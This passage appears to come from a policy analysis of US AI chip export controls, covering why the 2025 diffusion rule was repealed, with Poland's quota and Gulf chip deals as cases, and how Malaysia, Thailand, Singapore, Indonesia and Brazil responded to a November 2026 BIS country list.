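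BIS's explanation partly supports both accounts. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, noted that BIS had adopted the industry's criticisms, such as the claim that the rule would stifle innovation. BIS's complaint that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status" is closer to the Polish government's objections. But BIS presented the downgrade as damage to American diplomacy, an argument an American company could just as easily make.

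The administration's wish to make deals explains what happened in the Gulf. Before the repeal, US officials were considering replacing the tiers with agreements between governments, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. BIS announced the repeal as Trump began his Gulf visit, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the administration acted partly to allow chip exports to the region.

The numbers fit this explanation. G42's share of the preliminary UAE agreement was about 100,000 chips a year, which would have come to 6,000 million TPP a year if they were all GB300s. The diffusion rule would have allowed an approved company from Tier 2 only 5,064 million TPP in total by 2027, so the administration could hardly have offered G42 those chips and kept the quotas.

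Washington kept the older licence requirements for the Gulf. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that the chips did not flow after the repeal and that approvals moved slowly until November 2025. Washington had removed the limit on what it could offer the UAE while keeping the power to refuse. That fits officials who wanted to bargain better than officials who mainly wanted to please either Nvidia or the Emiratis.

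Washington stopped enforcing Poland's quota and asked for nothing in return, so deal-making doesn't explain this case well. Industry pressure and diplomatic protest both explain it well, but the evidence from 2025 isn't enough to fully separate their effects because Nvidia and Warsaw wanted the same thing.

The 2026 rule is a partial test, because its exemption from the new licence favours American-owned buyers over local ones. An administration that mainly feared offending foreign governments would probably not have chosen this arrangement. The test is imperfect, since the Megaspeed allegations had given officials a stronger security reason to act, and Nvidia also stood to lose sales in those countries. Still, American companies and the pursuit of deals probably did more to end the diffusion rule than protests from abroad, though the protests may have helped by giving the companies and those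 seeking deals an argument.

Even if Sikorski did persuade Rubio, this was not quite accountability, because Rubio could choose to listen to a friendly minister and help but accepted no duty to do so. Sikorski admitted that Poland's quota had been five times what the country needed. "But we were annoyed there were some categories and groups", he said, according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. His complaint was mostly about status, and repealing the tiers settled it without anyone having to explain why Poland had been in the second tier.

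### Five governments respond to the 2026 list

None of the five governments appears to have said that BIS consulted it before listing it in November 2026. Singapore came closest when two of its ministries said on 17 November that they had been "engaging" American authorities on the measure's scope and implementation, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They did not say when the talks began or whether Singapore had been able to object to its inclusion.

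Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that her government was "prepared" for the rule. She might have meant that Washington had warned it, or only that it had followed the news. She also promised closer checks on data centres, because Thailand did not want to be a route for American chips to reach China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about the likely effects. Ang reports that Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI, and that BIS listed Indonesia later the same year.

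Brazil's government was also assessing the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

Malaysia's response is the most fully documented in public. On 13 November, before BIS filed the rule, its trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips brought into the country. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was still asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the restrictions on providing data centre services to others. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially told Malaysia its requirements.

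Johari could have read the published text, so Malaysia had some information about the rule. But a published rule leaves some questions about a particular data centre open, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that Malaysian companies were also asking for clearer guidance.

Malaysia complied while it waited, asking data centres to follow the American rules and avoid the Megaspeed companies that Washington had blacklisted. It had a lot to protect, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

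On 1 December Johari told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of who was importing the chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he had asked Washington for a list of the importers.

His admission supports part of BIS's case, because a government that doesn't know who is importing advanced chips will find it hard to stop anyone from re-exporting them. Malaysia's 2025 permit requirement has evidently not solved the problem. But the admission also shows how an explanation could help Washington. BIS receives reports from sellers and could give Malaysia at least some of the importers' names in confidence. If it refuses, it should not treat every failure to find those companies as toleration of smuggling.

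Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. But he said it would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had put this position to Trump, Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer.

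Anwar's line does not closely match the BIS rule, which is about data centres and does not forbid a Chinese company to build a chip factory in Penang. Either the talks cover demands that go beyond the rule, or Anwar was refusing something BIS had not asked for. In that case, he could sound firm at home without giving up anything in Washington.

On 6 December, Anwar said that Malaysia was "still negotiating" and that he had sent two ministers to ask chipmakers how the restrictions would affect them. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026), he had also discussed a joint response with Singapore's prime minister and might raise it with Indonesia's president. He wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which four of the five listed countries belong, to take a common position.

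BIS does not appear to have changed the list so far. The comment period is still open, so it is too early to judge what the formal process will achieve.

### What the 2025 reversal left behind

The repeal freed Poland from its quota, but it does not oblige Washington to warn Poland before restricting its access to chips again. The consultations that Polish officials won in January 2025 concerned the old rule and gave Poland no lasting right to be consulted about future restrictions.

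Malaysia and Thailand had less reason to welcome the repeal, even at the time. On 8 May 2025, five days before BIS announced it, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that the administration seemed ready to put new controls on both countries because of smuggling. They also expected smugglers to move elsewhere after each new restriction, perhaps to India or Latin America. If so, countries that can buy chips freely today could later face controls, whether or not their governments have done anything wrong.

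BIS's own criticism of downgrading may be the most useful thing the listed countries got from the reversal, because BIS now threatens to downgrade countries itself. BIS can reasonably say that the old rule downgraded countries without evidence while the new one responds to smuggling, but that gives Malaysia grounds to ask for evidence of the smuggling.

Grant and Keohane give farm subsidies as an example of how this can work. Rich countries had spent years criticising one another's agricultural protectionism, so they struggled to defend their own subsidies when poor countries attacked them at the World Trade Organization. Embarrassment was not enough by itself, and the poor countries also refused to make trade agreements without concessions on the subsidies.

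ASEAN's members could also withhold the help Washington wants from their customs officers in catching smugglers. But refusing would be a serious risk for Malaysia, since BIS might treat it as tolerating smuggling and impose penalties. Anwar stressed the importance of exports to the United States, which he put at 100 billion ringgit, or about $24 billion. ASEAN's members could much more safely keep helping and file a joint comment before 19 January asking BIS to publish its test for listing a country.
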